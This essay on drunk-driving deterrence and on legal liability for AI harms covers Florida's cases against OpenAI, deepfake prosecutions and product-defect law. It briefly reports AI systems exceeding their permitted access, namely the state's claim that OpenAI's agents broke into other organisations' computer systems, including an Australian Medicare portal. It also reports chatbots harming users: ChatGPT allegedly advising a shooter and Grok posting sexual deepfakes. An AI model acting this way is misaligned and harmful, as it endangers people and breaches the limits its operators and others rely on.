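In the United States, drunk driving gained much of its moral stigma after 1980. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Drivers (MADD, now Mothers Against Drunk Driving) in California in August of that year, a few months after a hit-and-run driver with several drunk-driving convictions killed her daughter. According to the Communication Initiative's *Social Construction of an Alcohol Problem*, a summary of a 1988 article by the sociologist Craig Reinarman, MADD's members monitored courtrooms, supported bereaved families and gave emotional press conferences at which they described drunk drivers as violent killers. Politicians risked nothing by supporting them, since hardly anyone would argue with a grieving mother. The summary credits MADD with arguably hundreds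 of changes to state and federal law.

But it goes too far in claiming that almost nobody saw drunk driving as a major social problem before MADD. The federal government had already paid for local enforcement projects in the 1970s, and Ross was reviewing a large international literature by 1981. Ross suspected that Americans who told pollsters that drunk driving was a serious offence were picturing a very drunk driver who kills someone. Jurors were more forgiving of an ordinary driver whom a patrol had stopped. MADD changed whom people sympathised with by asking them to think of a child killed by a drunk driver in both cases.

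A bereaved parent also helped change the law in France. A father whose son had reportedly been killed by a drunk driver persuaded a member of parliament to propose a tougher law, which took effect in July 1978. It let the police set up roadblocks and test every driver who came through.

### Large effects that faded

Ross evaluated the British Act with an interrupted time series. He took monthly casualty figures for several years before and after the law, removed seasonal variation, and tested whether the level or slope changed when the law took effect. Between September and October 1967, deaths and serious injuries fell by 66 percent on weekend nights, when drinking is common, but barely changed during weekday commuting hours, when few drivers have been drinking. Better roads or milder weather are therefore unlikely to have caused the drop.

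Surveys fit the same explanation. Before the Act, 49 percent of pub-goers said they went home by car, compared with 37 percent a few months after it. People drove as many miles and bought as much alcohol as before, but more of them avoided driving after drinking.

Later modelling of the British figures also controlled for traffic, rainfall and alcohol consumption, and again showed a significant fall in casualties. The Act accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variation in monthly casualties, compared with 48.8 percent for traffic and rain together. That small share doesn't mean the effect was trivial, because the law changed only once, while traffic and rain change every month.

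The improvement did not last. Among drivers killed in crashes, the share above the legal limit fell from 32 percent in 1967, before the Act, to 20 percent in 1968, but had risen to 38 percent by 1975. Ross thought that publicity had led drivers to overestimate their chances of being caught and that they gradually learned from experience that the risk was lower. In 1970, British police gave about one breath test for every two million miles driven, and they had used their testing kits so rarely that the government threw out hundreds of thousands of expired ones.

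This explanation is plausible, but as Ross admitted, nobody had measured what drivers believed. A police campaign in the English county of Cheshire offers some support. For one week in July 1975, the chief constable quietly had his officers test every driver they investigated at night for a crash or traffic offence. They gave 284 tests, up from 31 in the same period a year earlier, but serious crashes did not fall that month. When he repeated this for nearly a month in September, motoring groups and local politicians protested loudly, and serious crashes fell significantly. The protests may have helped by making drivers aware of the tests, but the September campaign was also much longer.

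France's drunk-driving law appears to have reduced road deaths only temporarily, even though roadblocks should have made its threat more credible. *Deterrence of Drinking and Driving in France* (Ross, McCleary and Epperlein, 1982) estimated that deaths fell at first by 155 a month, or 13.9 percent, and that 95 percent of the effect had gone after 12.9 months. The law prevented about 694 deaths and 11,000 injuries. On weekend nights in the mostly rural areas that the gendarmerie policed, crashes causing injury fell by 35 percent. The precise 12.9-month figure deserves some caution because the statistical model assumed that the effect would start abruptly and then fade, as Ross and his colleagues expected from the British case.

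### Being caught and being punished

The British Act made it easier to test and convict drivers, which made punishment more certain, or at least made it seem more certain. It did not increase the penalty, although these laws are often described as tough. The punishment that drivers feared most, losing their licence for a year, dated from 1962.

Ross concluded from the studies available in 1981 that harsher sentences had no effect on drunk driving when the chance of being caught stayed the same. Crackdowns in Chicago and in an Australian town he calls "Traffictown" changed the official figures, but probably because officials were recording offences differently or charging people with something else. Severe sentences can make punishment less certain if police ignore offences, prosecutors accept pleas to lesser charges and juries acquit. One estimate he quotes is that an American could drive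 drunk between 200 and 2,000 times for each arrest, a risk so low that a driver can ignore almost any penalty.

Ross therefore proposed making a routine first offence a civil matter for an administrative agency. The driver would lose his licence for a few weeks and would not go to jail, but the penalty would come faster and probably more often. Portugal later gave its drug panels a similar legal basis, though for different reasons.

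Hansen's study of Washington State attributes a larger effect to punishment. It uses a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Drivers who test at 0.079 and 0.081 have nearly the same amount of alcohol in their blood, but only the second is over the limit. Drivers cannot control their reading that finely, so chance largely determines which side they land on. Hansen checked drivers' age, sex, race and previous tests and found that none changed abruptly at the limit.

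He selected the stops made from 1999 to 2007 from a set of 512,964 records and followed each driver for four years. Drivers who tested just over 0.08 were up to 2 percentage points less likely than those just under it to be stopped again on suspicion of drunk driving, a fall of 17 percent. At 0.15, where Washington's penalties become harsher, the rate fell by a further percentage point, or about 9 percent.

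The result at 0.08 reflects several consequences that change together, and Hansen could not separate their effects. Jail time and fines rise, courts become more likely to order an alcohol assessment or treatment, and the licensing department automatically suspends the driver's licence. Suspension alone probably does not explain the gap in reoffending, because it lasts only 90 days for a first offence and the gap kept growing as he extended the follow-up to about six years.

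Ross and Hansen can both be right, because they studied different people. Ross asked whether the threat of punishment changed the behaviour of drivers in general, most of whom the police would never stop. Hansen's drivers had all been stopped at least once and knew it could happen to them. The severity of the punishment may matter more to people who already believe they could be caught.

In December 2014 Scotland lowered its blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.05 percent, with little extra enforcement, while England and Wales kept theirs. *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues, 2018) compared weekly accident rates in the two places from 2013 to 2016, using automatic traffic counters to adjust for the amount of driving. Scotland's rate did not change significantly (rate ratio 1.01, 95 percent confidence interval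 0.94 to 1.08), but it rose by 7 percent relative to England and Wales. A lower limit is unlikely to cause accidents, so some other difference between the two places probably explains the relative rise, and it could also have hidden a small benefit.

Haghpanahan and colleagues suggest that the result was disappointing because enforcement was weak, since the police had no power to test at random and no additional resources. A study of 15 European countries gives this some support. It linked limits of 0.05 or lower to 7.4 percent fewer road deaths for the distance driven, but the estimate shrank to 4.3 percent and was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for random breath testing.

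Recorded drink-driving offences in Scotland did fall, by 12.5 percent in the first nine months of the new limit, according to police data cited in the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *A brief history of drink-driving policy*. But the number of recorded offences depends partly on how many drivers the police test, so it is a poor substitute for the number of accidents.

### The killer drunk and the brewer

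Gusfield objected that the idea of the "killer drunk" draws attention away from roads and institutions. For example, a man who leaves a bar drunk and hits a tree might have survived in a sturdier car or on a road without trees beside it, and he would not have been driving if there had been a bus. Opponents of the French law made a cruder version of the same complaint, accusing the state of shifting its own responsibility for the highways onto the people who used them.

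Ross had some sympathy with this view, although he spent much of his career studying deterrence. He suggested defining the problem as death and injury in crashes, whatever caused them. A car that protects a drunk driver also protects one who falls asleep or has a heart attack. Governments also find it easier to enforce rules on a few carmakers than on millions of drivers. (The Haddon matrix, a public-health grid that sorts the causes of an injury into person, vehicle and surroundings, follows similar reasoning.)

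The best reply to Gusfield is that blaming drivers seems to have saved many lives. Broughton (1990) concluded in *Trends in Drink/Driving Revealed by Recent Road Accident Data* that casualties in British drink-driving accidents fell by about half between 1979 and 1988. Police did not test every driver in an accident, so he compared casualties between 10 pm and 4 am with those during the rest of the day. On roads in built-up areas, night-time deaths fell from 38 percent of the daytime number to 25 percent. Safer cars should have reduced deaths at all hours, so this relative fall suggests that fewer people were driving drunk. Better street lighting or changes in when people went out could explain part of the fall.

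The reason their behaviour changed is less clear. The ratio dropped sharply in 1983, when Britain introduced breath tests that counted as evidence in court and increased penalties, but it had been falling since about 1980 and kept falling afterwards. Broughton thought repeated publicity campaigns might have contributed. The Institute of Alcohol Studies reports that drink-driving deaths have stayed largely unchanged since 2010, and that police in England gave 25 percent fewer breath tests in 2015 than in 2011.

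This evidence does not disprove Gusfield's claim, but Britain blamed drivers and made travel safer at the same time. The Act that brought in the 1983 changes also made seat belts compulsory and introduced new licensing rules for learner motorcyclists. Broughton estimated that all these measures together prevented 490 deaths in their first year.

Gusfield's argument is stronger on who benefited from blaming drivers. In 1982 the Canadian brewer Labatt launched a campaign called "Please Don't Drink and Drive", which its web page *Responsible Drinking* describes as the first responsible-drinking media campaign by a North American brewer. One historical reading is that the campaign helped move responsibility for drunk driving from institutions to individuals, and that the Canadian state took on new regulatory functions in the process rather than shrinking.

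The campaign was also unlikely to hurt the company's sales. British drinkers bought as much alcohol after the 1967 Act as before, and French wine sales did not fall after 1978. In Scotland, the lower limit reduced alcohol sales in bars and restaurants by only 0.7 percent and had no clear effect on sales in shops. A brewer could therefore sincerely oppose drunk driving and still prefer that people blame alcohol harm on drunk drivers rather than on causes such as cheap drink or heavy advertising.

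American alcohol producers also came to support MADD. Television networks were less enthusiastic about a rival group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, than about MADD, because it targeted the alcohol advertising that the networks sold. *How the Alcohol Industry Steers Governments Away From Effective Strategies* (2025), from the public-health organisation Vital Strategies, is a recent criticism of the industry.

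### Cars that test the driver

A more recent approach is to make the car prevent the offence. An ignition interlock is a breath tester that stops the car from starting if the driver has drunk too much. In Washington State, a driver with a suspended licence can return to the road early by paying roughly $100 for a special licence and $20 a month for the device. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes interlocks as proven to work for people with a previous conviction. The criminal law thus determines which drivers have the device fitted.

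In 2021, Congress decided to extend the idea to all drivers. It told NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring new passenger cars to detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. Detection must be passive, meaning the driver does not have to blow into anything. A car could measure alcohol with breath or touch sensors, or infer impairment from the driver's eyes and steering.

In February 2026, NHTSA reported that it had not issued the rule and gave no date for doing so. No car in production could passively detect a driver at or above the 0.08 limit. Opponents call the requirement a "kill switch". Dallas Express' *Ready for Your Next Car to Decide If You're Too Impaired* reports that the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block funding for the requirement in January 2026. CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* reports that a separate bill to repeal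 it is still in committee.

The main technical obstacle is that sober trips far outnumber drunk ones. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and a government estimate for 2020 put episodes of alcohol-impaired driving at 127 million. A sensor that caught every drunk driver but wrongly stopped one sober driver in a thousand would stop about 227 million sober trips a year, so nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. That is more than the "millions to tens of millions" of errors that NHTSA gives for a system that is 99.9 percent accurate, but it follows from simple multiplication. Police breath tests have less of this problem because officers usually test people they already have some reason to suspect.

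NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or higher, about 30 percent of all American road deaths that year.

### A breathalyser for AI?

The evidence on certainty suggests that an AI developer would respond more to a high chance that someone will discover a dangerous failure than to a huge fine it doesn't expect to pay. The analogy is imperfect because a developer, unlike most drivers, has lawyers who can estimate how often regulators act, so it might not overestimate the risk even for the year or so that French drivers did. Ross's point about carmakers applies more easily to AI, since relatively few companies build the most widely used models and a regulator could inspect them all.

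The blood-alcohol limit has no agreed equivalent in AI. Police can measure alcohol in minutes, on the same scale for every driver, and decades of crash data show how the risk rises with the reading. No single measurement shows how risky a chatbot is. A model that answers questions about drug combinations safely may still give terrible advice about dizzy spells, and its score on a safety test depends on which questions the testers chose. The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation that went into training a model to help decide which models get extra scrutiny, but that number doesn't measure how safely a model behaves.

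An agreed limit would not be enough on its own. NHTSA has had a legal threshold for alcohol from the start, but it must also write an objective test that lets a carmaker know in advance whether a car will pass. More than four years after Congress acted, it was still developing that test. Like British courts between 1962 and 1967, courts that hear AI cases can consider test results but have no agreed figure above which a result is illegal.

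## Can an AI company be prosecuted for what its system does?

To convict an AI company when its chatbot contributes to a death, a prosecutor has to find a criminal act, a guilty state of mind and a causal link to the death, and then show that the law lets all three count against the company. This is harder than prosecuting a drunk-driving case, where the same person drank, drove and caused the crash. With a chatbot, these elements may be spread across the software that generated the words, the employees in several departments who shaped its behaviour, the executive who approved the release and, in some cases, the user who did the killing.

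Prosecutors sometimes win cases against companies over deaths. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained power line started the wildfire that destroyed the town of Paradise. The company paid a fine of about $3.5 million, and nobody went to prison.

### How a company commits a crime

A company can act only through people, so American law holds it responsible for crimes they commit on its behalf. The US Supreme Court accepted this in 1909, in a case about the New York Central railroad, whose managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. The railroad objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court replied that companies did most of the country's business and that Congress could hardly control them if they were immune from prosecution.

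Under the federal rule that grew out of this case, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime while doing the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be quite junior, and a company policy against the crime is no defence by itself. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels for joining a boycott of suppliers, even though managers had twice told the purchasing agent responsible not to take part.

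Many states make a company's guilt harder to prove. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a senior manager authorised the crime or recklessly tolerated it. State rules matter a good deal for AI because homicide is usually a state crime.

Proving what a company knew is also difficult, because each person in a large company knows only part of what is going on. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees of the Bank of New England knew about a reporting rule and about one customer's cash withdrawals. Later courts have been reluctant to use the same method to establish an *intent* that no single employee had.

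All these rules start from something an employee did or knew, so they fit a chatbot's output badly. If a human adviser at OpenAI had answered the messages of the man accused of the Florida State University shooting, prosecutors could ask what the adviser understood about his plans and hold the company responsible on that basis. Presumably no employee read ChatGPT's replies before it sent them. The engineers knew some users would be violent but had never heard of this man.

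The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes to close this gap by treating software as part of the company's mind. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis argues that courts should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by giving an employee's job to an algorithm.

That is a real danger, but the proposal works better for a program that sets prices or approves loans than for a chatbot. A lender's software makes a limited set of decisions for the lender's own purposes, while a chatbot holds millions of conversations on subjects its users choose. If a chatbot's developer were treated as knowing everything in those conversations, it would be treated as knowing about many crimes in advance, and it would have a reason to delete its logs.

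### Recklessness and causation

A prosecutor can avoid the question of what the chatbot "meant" by basing the charge on an earlier human decision, such as an executive's reckless decision to release it. In Florida, manslaughter includes killing by "culpable negligence", roughly a reckless disregard for human life, so the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended a death.

The best-known attempt to prosecute a company this way over a product's design failed. In 1978 three teenagers died in Indiana when a van hit their Ford Pinto from behind and the car caught fire. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, relying on evidence that the company knew the fuel tank was vulnerable. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. A conviction would have meant at most $30,000 in fines, far less than Ford had already lost in a civil suit over another Pinto fire.

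Causation can defeat a prosecution even when the company knew about the danger. In 1976 an explosion at a Warner-Lambert chewing-gum factory in New York killed six workers. The company had received warnings about explosive dust, but in 1980 the state's highest court dismissed the homicide charges because the prosecution had not shown that the company could have foreseen what ignited the dust.

A shooting makes causation even harder to prove, because a person chose to pull the trigger. Courts often treat a free and deliberate act as breaking the causal chain between an earlier mistake and the death, though they sometimes don't if the act was foreseeable. A prosecutor would have to argue that violence by users is such a predictable result of releasing a chatbot that it doesn't break the chain.

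The law of aiding and abetting offers a way around the problem of proving causation. Someone who helps a burglar by handing him a ladder can be guilty of the burglary even if the burglar could have found another ladder, so the prosecutor need not prove that the help made the difference. But the helper must have meant to help with the crime. Florida's standard jury instruction requires "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". In a chatbot case, a prosecutor who charges aiding and abetting instead of manslaughter therefore needs less proof of causation but must prove a guiltier state of mind, an intention that probably nobody at the company had.

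### Crimes without a guilty mind

Some offences require no guilty state of mind. They mostly concern areas such as food, medicines and pollution, where a careless business can hurt many people who cannot protect themselves. Under federal food and drug law, a company that ships contaminated food commits a misdemeanour even if nobody knew about the contamination.

The same law can make executives personally liable. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, because there were rats in one of its warehouses. Park had delegated the problem to subordinates, but the Court held him responsible because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had failed to do so. An executive who was truly powerless to prevent a violation has a defence. Park paid a $250 fine, but two owners of an egg company later received three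 months in jail each after a salmonella outbreak.

No comparable American offence covers chatbots in general. Congress or a state could create one, for example by making it a crime to release a model without certain tests and making a named executive responsible for them. Once legislators had agreed on the tests, prosecutors could prove the offence as easily as they prove drunk driving from a blood-alcohol reading. The punishment would have to be modest, because it seems unfair to imprison someone for years over a failure they did not know about.

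### Putting the AI on trial

Some scholars have asked whether a court could convict the AI itself, a question that predates ChatGPT. In 2014, two Swiss artists gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper a weekly bitcoin budget and let it buy items at random from an illegal online market. Its purchases included ecstasy. Police seized the items, but the artists did not face trial.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider cases where an AI does something that would be a crime for a person, but no human involved was reckless or even careless. They argue that convicting and punishing the AI could make developers and owners take more care, because they would stand to lose a valuable system, and could show victims that society condemns what happened to them.

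Abbott and Sarch oppose punishing AI itself, because doing so would require radical changes to the law, and treating AI as a legal person might lead to demands that it have rights as well. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for humans, combined with more civil liability. In their view, however, AI's lack of a guilty mind does not rule out punishment. A company has no mind of its own either, and courts convict companies by attributing employees' mental states to them. Legislators could write similar rules for AI, or use offences that need no guilty mind.

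In *Robot Criminals* (2019), Ying Hu supports criminal liability for robots, but only those that can make significant moral decisions, explain them to people and act without direct supervision. Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend disagree in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016). In their view, blame makes sense only for someone who can understand it, which robots of the time could not. They would instead hold the people who build and operate robots responsible, but warn that very broad criminal negligence rules could discourage useful machines.

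The practical case for punishing AI is weak even if one accepts the comparison with companies. The developer would pay any fine, because a model owns nothing. Deleting the model would hurt the developer only if it still wanted the model, and developers routinely retire models after a year or two. A court that wants to deter the developer can punish it directly. The remaining benefit of punishing the AI is the message this sends to victims, and some of them might well prefer to hear that a company did wrong rather than a program.

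### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida is now testing how far existing law goes. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. On April 9, 2026, Attorney General Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI that covered the shooting and harm to children (Fabbro, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). The criminal investigation began later that month, after prosecutors reviewed the gunman's ChatGPT logs. Uthmeier's office has since expanded it to include the killing of two University of South Florida students, whose accused killer also used ChatGPT.

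The theory is that OpenAI aided, abetted or counselled the shooting. "ChatGPT offered significant advice to the shooter," Uthmeier said, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026). Advice can amount to aiding a crime, but prosecutors must also prove intent. The claim that a person in ChatGPT's place would face a murder charge leaves out that requirement. A person who gave the same answers without guessing what they were for would have a good defence.

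OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime, had not encouraged it, and had only given factual answers that anyone could find on the internet. It also said it had shared information with the police on its own initiative. Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist at the University of South Florida, compared OpenAI to a carmaker whose customer uses a car to kill someone. The comparison helps with the question of intent but not with foresight, because a carmaker doesn't talk with the driver on the way.

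Two earlier civil cases show how much intent matters. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. For the purposes of that ruling, the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit that accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of aiding a terrorist attack by the Islamic State. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their services, but had treated those supporters like any other users. ChatGPT is more involved than those platforms were because it composes its answers, but OpenAI's intent is much closer to the platforms' than to the publisher's.

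Eugene Volokh, a specialist in free-speech law at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Central Florida Public Media that criminal charges would be difficult. He also worried that a successful case might require developers to monitor users and guess which of them are planning crimes.

The Florida Attorney General's Office may have subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and staff lists to build a different kind of case, one based on recklessness. It wanted every version of the policies from March 2024, more than a year before the shooting, to April 2026, a year after it, with the date of each change. The last staff list it requested was for the day of the shooting. These records are unlikely to show that anyone wanted a massacre, but they might show that a particular manager knew ChatGPT handled violent users badly and did nothing about it. That would be evidence of recklessness, but prosecutors would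 still have to show that this failure caused the deaths.

### The lawsuits over the shooting

The widow of one of the dead sued OpenAI in federal court soon after the criminal investigation began, and other victims followed. One of them, the survivor Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

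OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss these cases. In response to one woman's suit, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a motion against three of the suits, it also argued that ChatGPT is not legally a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

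Uthmeier's office filed its own civil suit on June 1. Its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains ten counts. Four are under the state's law against deceptive and unfair business practices, and the others include negligence, gross negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance (harming the health or safety of the community). The state wrote that ChatGPT had "aided and abetted" mass shooters, but none of the counts requires the state to prove that crime.

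The state has less to prove about the company's state of mind here than in a criminal court. It can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the business-practices law, and a violation counts as wilful if the company *should have known* that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 children, the penalties could reach $100 million. By comparison, the ordinary maximum fine for manslaughter in Florida is $10,000 a count, though a court can impose a fine of up to twice what the offender gained from the crime.

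The suit also names Sam Altman as a defendant. The state alleges that he chose which features went into ChatGPT and personally pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. This resembles the argument against Park, the supermarket president, but Park was guilty because of his position and authority, whereas the state alleges that Altman made the harmful decisions himself. If the state finds evidence of that, it could also help the criminal investigators.

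OpenAI then moved the case to federal court, where it stayed for much of the summer. It went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The company argued that the suit raised federal questions because the state accuses it of collecting children's data in breach of a federal privacy law. The state had cited that law only to show that the conduct was unfair under Florida's own law. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, ruling that the federal court had no jurisdiction over such claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

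### A new crime and a halt to new models

*Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reports that Uthmeier proposed a law on September 8 that would punish companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. Such a statute could attribute the chatbot's conduct directly to the company, as Diamantis wants courts to do. Uthmeier apparently sees a gap in the present law, or at least would prefer not to depend on it. The new law can't be applied to the shooting, because the US Constitution forbids states to punish people for acts that were not crimes at the time.

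Legislators would still have to define what it means for a chatbot to engage in a crime. If the definition covers any answer a criminal finds useful, a developer could be guilty because its chatbot explained how locks work. If the definition requires the chatbot to have "known" about the user's plan, courts would again have to look for a state of mind in software.

The injunction that the state requested on September 28 would halt new models until OpenAI has independent safety guardrails, and it would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the state also objects to the chatbot's use of the first person and to features that prolong conversations.

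Much of the evidence in this motion is unrelated to the shooting. The state cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, including an Australian Medicare portal. Its lawyers also wrote that OpenAI has "asked the government to tie them to the mast," and they quote the company's public support for outside limits on AI development.

A Florida court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff will probably win the case and would meanwhile suffer harm that money can't repair. The request to keep children off ChatGPT follows fairly directly from the complaint. The request about new models follows much less directly, because the state has to connect false advertising and unsafe conversations in Florida to OpenAI's research in California.

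| Proceeding | What it can obtain that the others cannot | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigation | A conviction, and prison for any guilty individual | Proving intent, or else proving that recklessness caused the deaths |
| Victims' federal suits | Compensation paid directly to the people who sued | Whether OpenAI owed a duty to people its user attacked |
| State's civil suit | Penalties for each violation and permanent orders covering all of Florida | Proving deception, a defect or a public nuisance |
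| Temporary injunction | Restrictions on OpenAI before any trial | Showing that the state will probably win and that the harm cannot wait |
| Proposed criminal law | A crime written specifically for chatbots | The legislature must pass it, and it would apply only to future conduct |

None of these proceedings is likely to establish how often ChatGPT helps someone who goes on to commit violence. A health agency would have started with that question. It would ask OpenAI how many conversations involve threats, how many of those the company's reviewers notice, and what happens after they do. It would also study whether people who discuss violence with a chatbot become more or less likely to act on it, and compare versions of ChatGPT to see which safeguards worked.

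These questions bear on Volokh's worry about monitoring. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a detector flags all of them but also flags one in every 10,000 harmless users. It would flag about 10,000 harmless people, or 100 for every attacker. Whether the police should hear about everyone flagged depends on numbers like these, which prosecutors have little reason to collect because they don't need them to investigate a murder.

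### Sexual deepfakes

Prosecutors have had far more success with AI-generated sexual images, mainly because they have usually charged the user. The user chooses the victim, asks for the picture and often spreads it, so the same person commits the act and has the intent. When it announced the OpenAI investigation, the Florida Attorney General's Office mentioned a man serving 135 years for possessing child sexual abuse material, some of it made with AI. Another man faced 100 charges, 46 of them over AI-generated images. In March 2026 Florida raised the penalty for such material. Arizona prosecutors also charged an individual after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, bringing charges against the safety driver but not the company.

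The new offences forbid users to do different things. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic fakes, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty as a consumer-protection rule. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 goes further by making it a crime to create such an image of an adult, or ask someone else to, even if nobody publishes it.

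American constitutional law limits what the offences can cover. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make obscene pictures of children who did not exist. The next year a judge dismissed the charge of possessing them, relying on a Supreme Court decision that protects possession of obscene material at home, but let the other charges proceed. Prosecutors did not charge the company behind Stable Diffusion.

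Makers of "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, are the next easiest to prosecute. Such a tool has hardly any other use, and its advertising often makes the purpose plain, so a prosecutor can infer intent from the product. In 2025 the British government included a related offence in its Crime and Policing Bill: making, possessing or supplying an AI model "optimised" to create sexual images of children, with up to five years in prison. The government later promised to ban nudification tools as well.

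The word "optimised" keeps most general-purpose developers outside the offence. But a developer that tested whether its model could produce child abuse images risked committing a separate crime by making one, so the strict ban discouraged tests that could prevent such crimes. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let approved developers and child-protection organisations run these tests legally.

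French prosecutors are investigating the social network X, partly over the output of a general-purpose system, its chatbot Grok. Around the start of 2026, users asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over other matters, including Grok posts that denied the Holocaust, and they added the sexual deepfakes to the investigation. In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices. The prosecutors summoned X's owner, Elon Musk, and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images. X denied wrongdoing and described the search as political.

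French law makes a company guilty of crimes that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. This rule is narrower than the American federal one, which may partly explain the interest in Musk and Yaccarino. The same prosecutors' office had already pursued an executive, Telegram founder Pavel Durov, over what users of the messaging service did. In 2024 French judges placed him under formal investigation for complicity in crimes on the service.

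The French prosecutors have some advantages over Florida's. Publishing a sexual deepfake without consent is itself a crime in France, and Grok's pictures appeared on a network that its owner controlled, so nobody has to prove that a private conversation led to a later shooting. Knowledge may also be easier to prove. OpenAI can plausibly argue that it didn't know what one user was planning, but newspapers and ministers were complaining about Grok's images while it was still producing them. If X's managers could have switched the feature off but decided not to, prosecutors could base a charge on that human decision.

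## What changes when an AI failure is treated as a product defect?

A product defect claim can succeed without proof that anyone is guilty. French prosecutors need to learn what X's managers knew about Grok's pictures, but a family suing a chatbot company can focus on the chatbot itself. Families in these cases usually argue that a safer version would have prevented the injury.

### Three kinds of defect

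American courts recognise three kinds of product defect, whose history Sharkey (2024) traces in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own blueprint, as when a Coca-Cola bottle explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. A design defect is a danger in the blueprint itself. A failure to warn occurs when the company doesn't tell users about a risk that isn't obvious.

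Strict liability best fits manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that explodes. The company can test its bottles and spread the cost of injuries across all its customers, while the injured person has little chance of proving that someone at the factory was careless. Courts found these reasons weaker for designs and warnings, and most now ask whether the design or warning was reasonable, which is close to a negligence test. Because most claims against chatbots concern design or warnings, "strict" product liability is less strict for them than the name suggests.

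Software seldom has manufacturing defects, because every copy is the same. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* gives a possible example, in which a company promises that its scan-reading AI will learn from radiologists' corrections but forgets to include that feature. A chatbot's answers might also be said to have manufacturing defects. Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, but a model picks its words partly by chance, so an occasional user gets an answer that breaks the rules, much as an occasional buyer gets a bottle that explodes. The developer would reply that the randomness is part of the design, and a court would probably agree. Plaintiffs still have a reason to argue that the answer is a manufacturing defect, because the developer's care would then be no defence.

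Warning claims are simpler. ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes, and the man who took ibuprofen with warfarin would argue that this notice was too general to warn him about drug combinations. Sharkey points out that a company's duty to warn can also continue after the sale. That could matter a good deal for chatbots, because the developer often has records of the conversations in which new dangers appear.

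### Two tests for a dangerous design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors can apply this to a familiar product from their own experience. They have less experience to draw on with chatbots, and the test can favour either side. People who know that chatbots make mistakes may expect occasional bad medical advice, but hardly anyone expects a homework helper to discuss a teenager's plans for suicide.

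Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. The 1998 *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law that does not bind courts, contains a stricter version. It requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger and kept the product's benefits. Few states have adopted that requirement, according to Sharkey, though most use some form of risk-utility test. Even where the law doesn't require an alternative, a jury will want to know what the company should have done instead.

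California, where most of the chatbot suits are, is unusually favourable to plaintiffs. A 1978 decision by its Supreme Court lets them use either test. Under the risk-benefit test, they need only show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### Ending the conversation

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they asked for design changes including age verification, parental consent and the automatic ending of conversations that turn to methods of suicide or self-harm.

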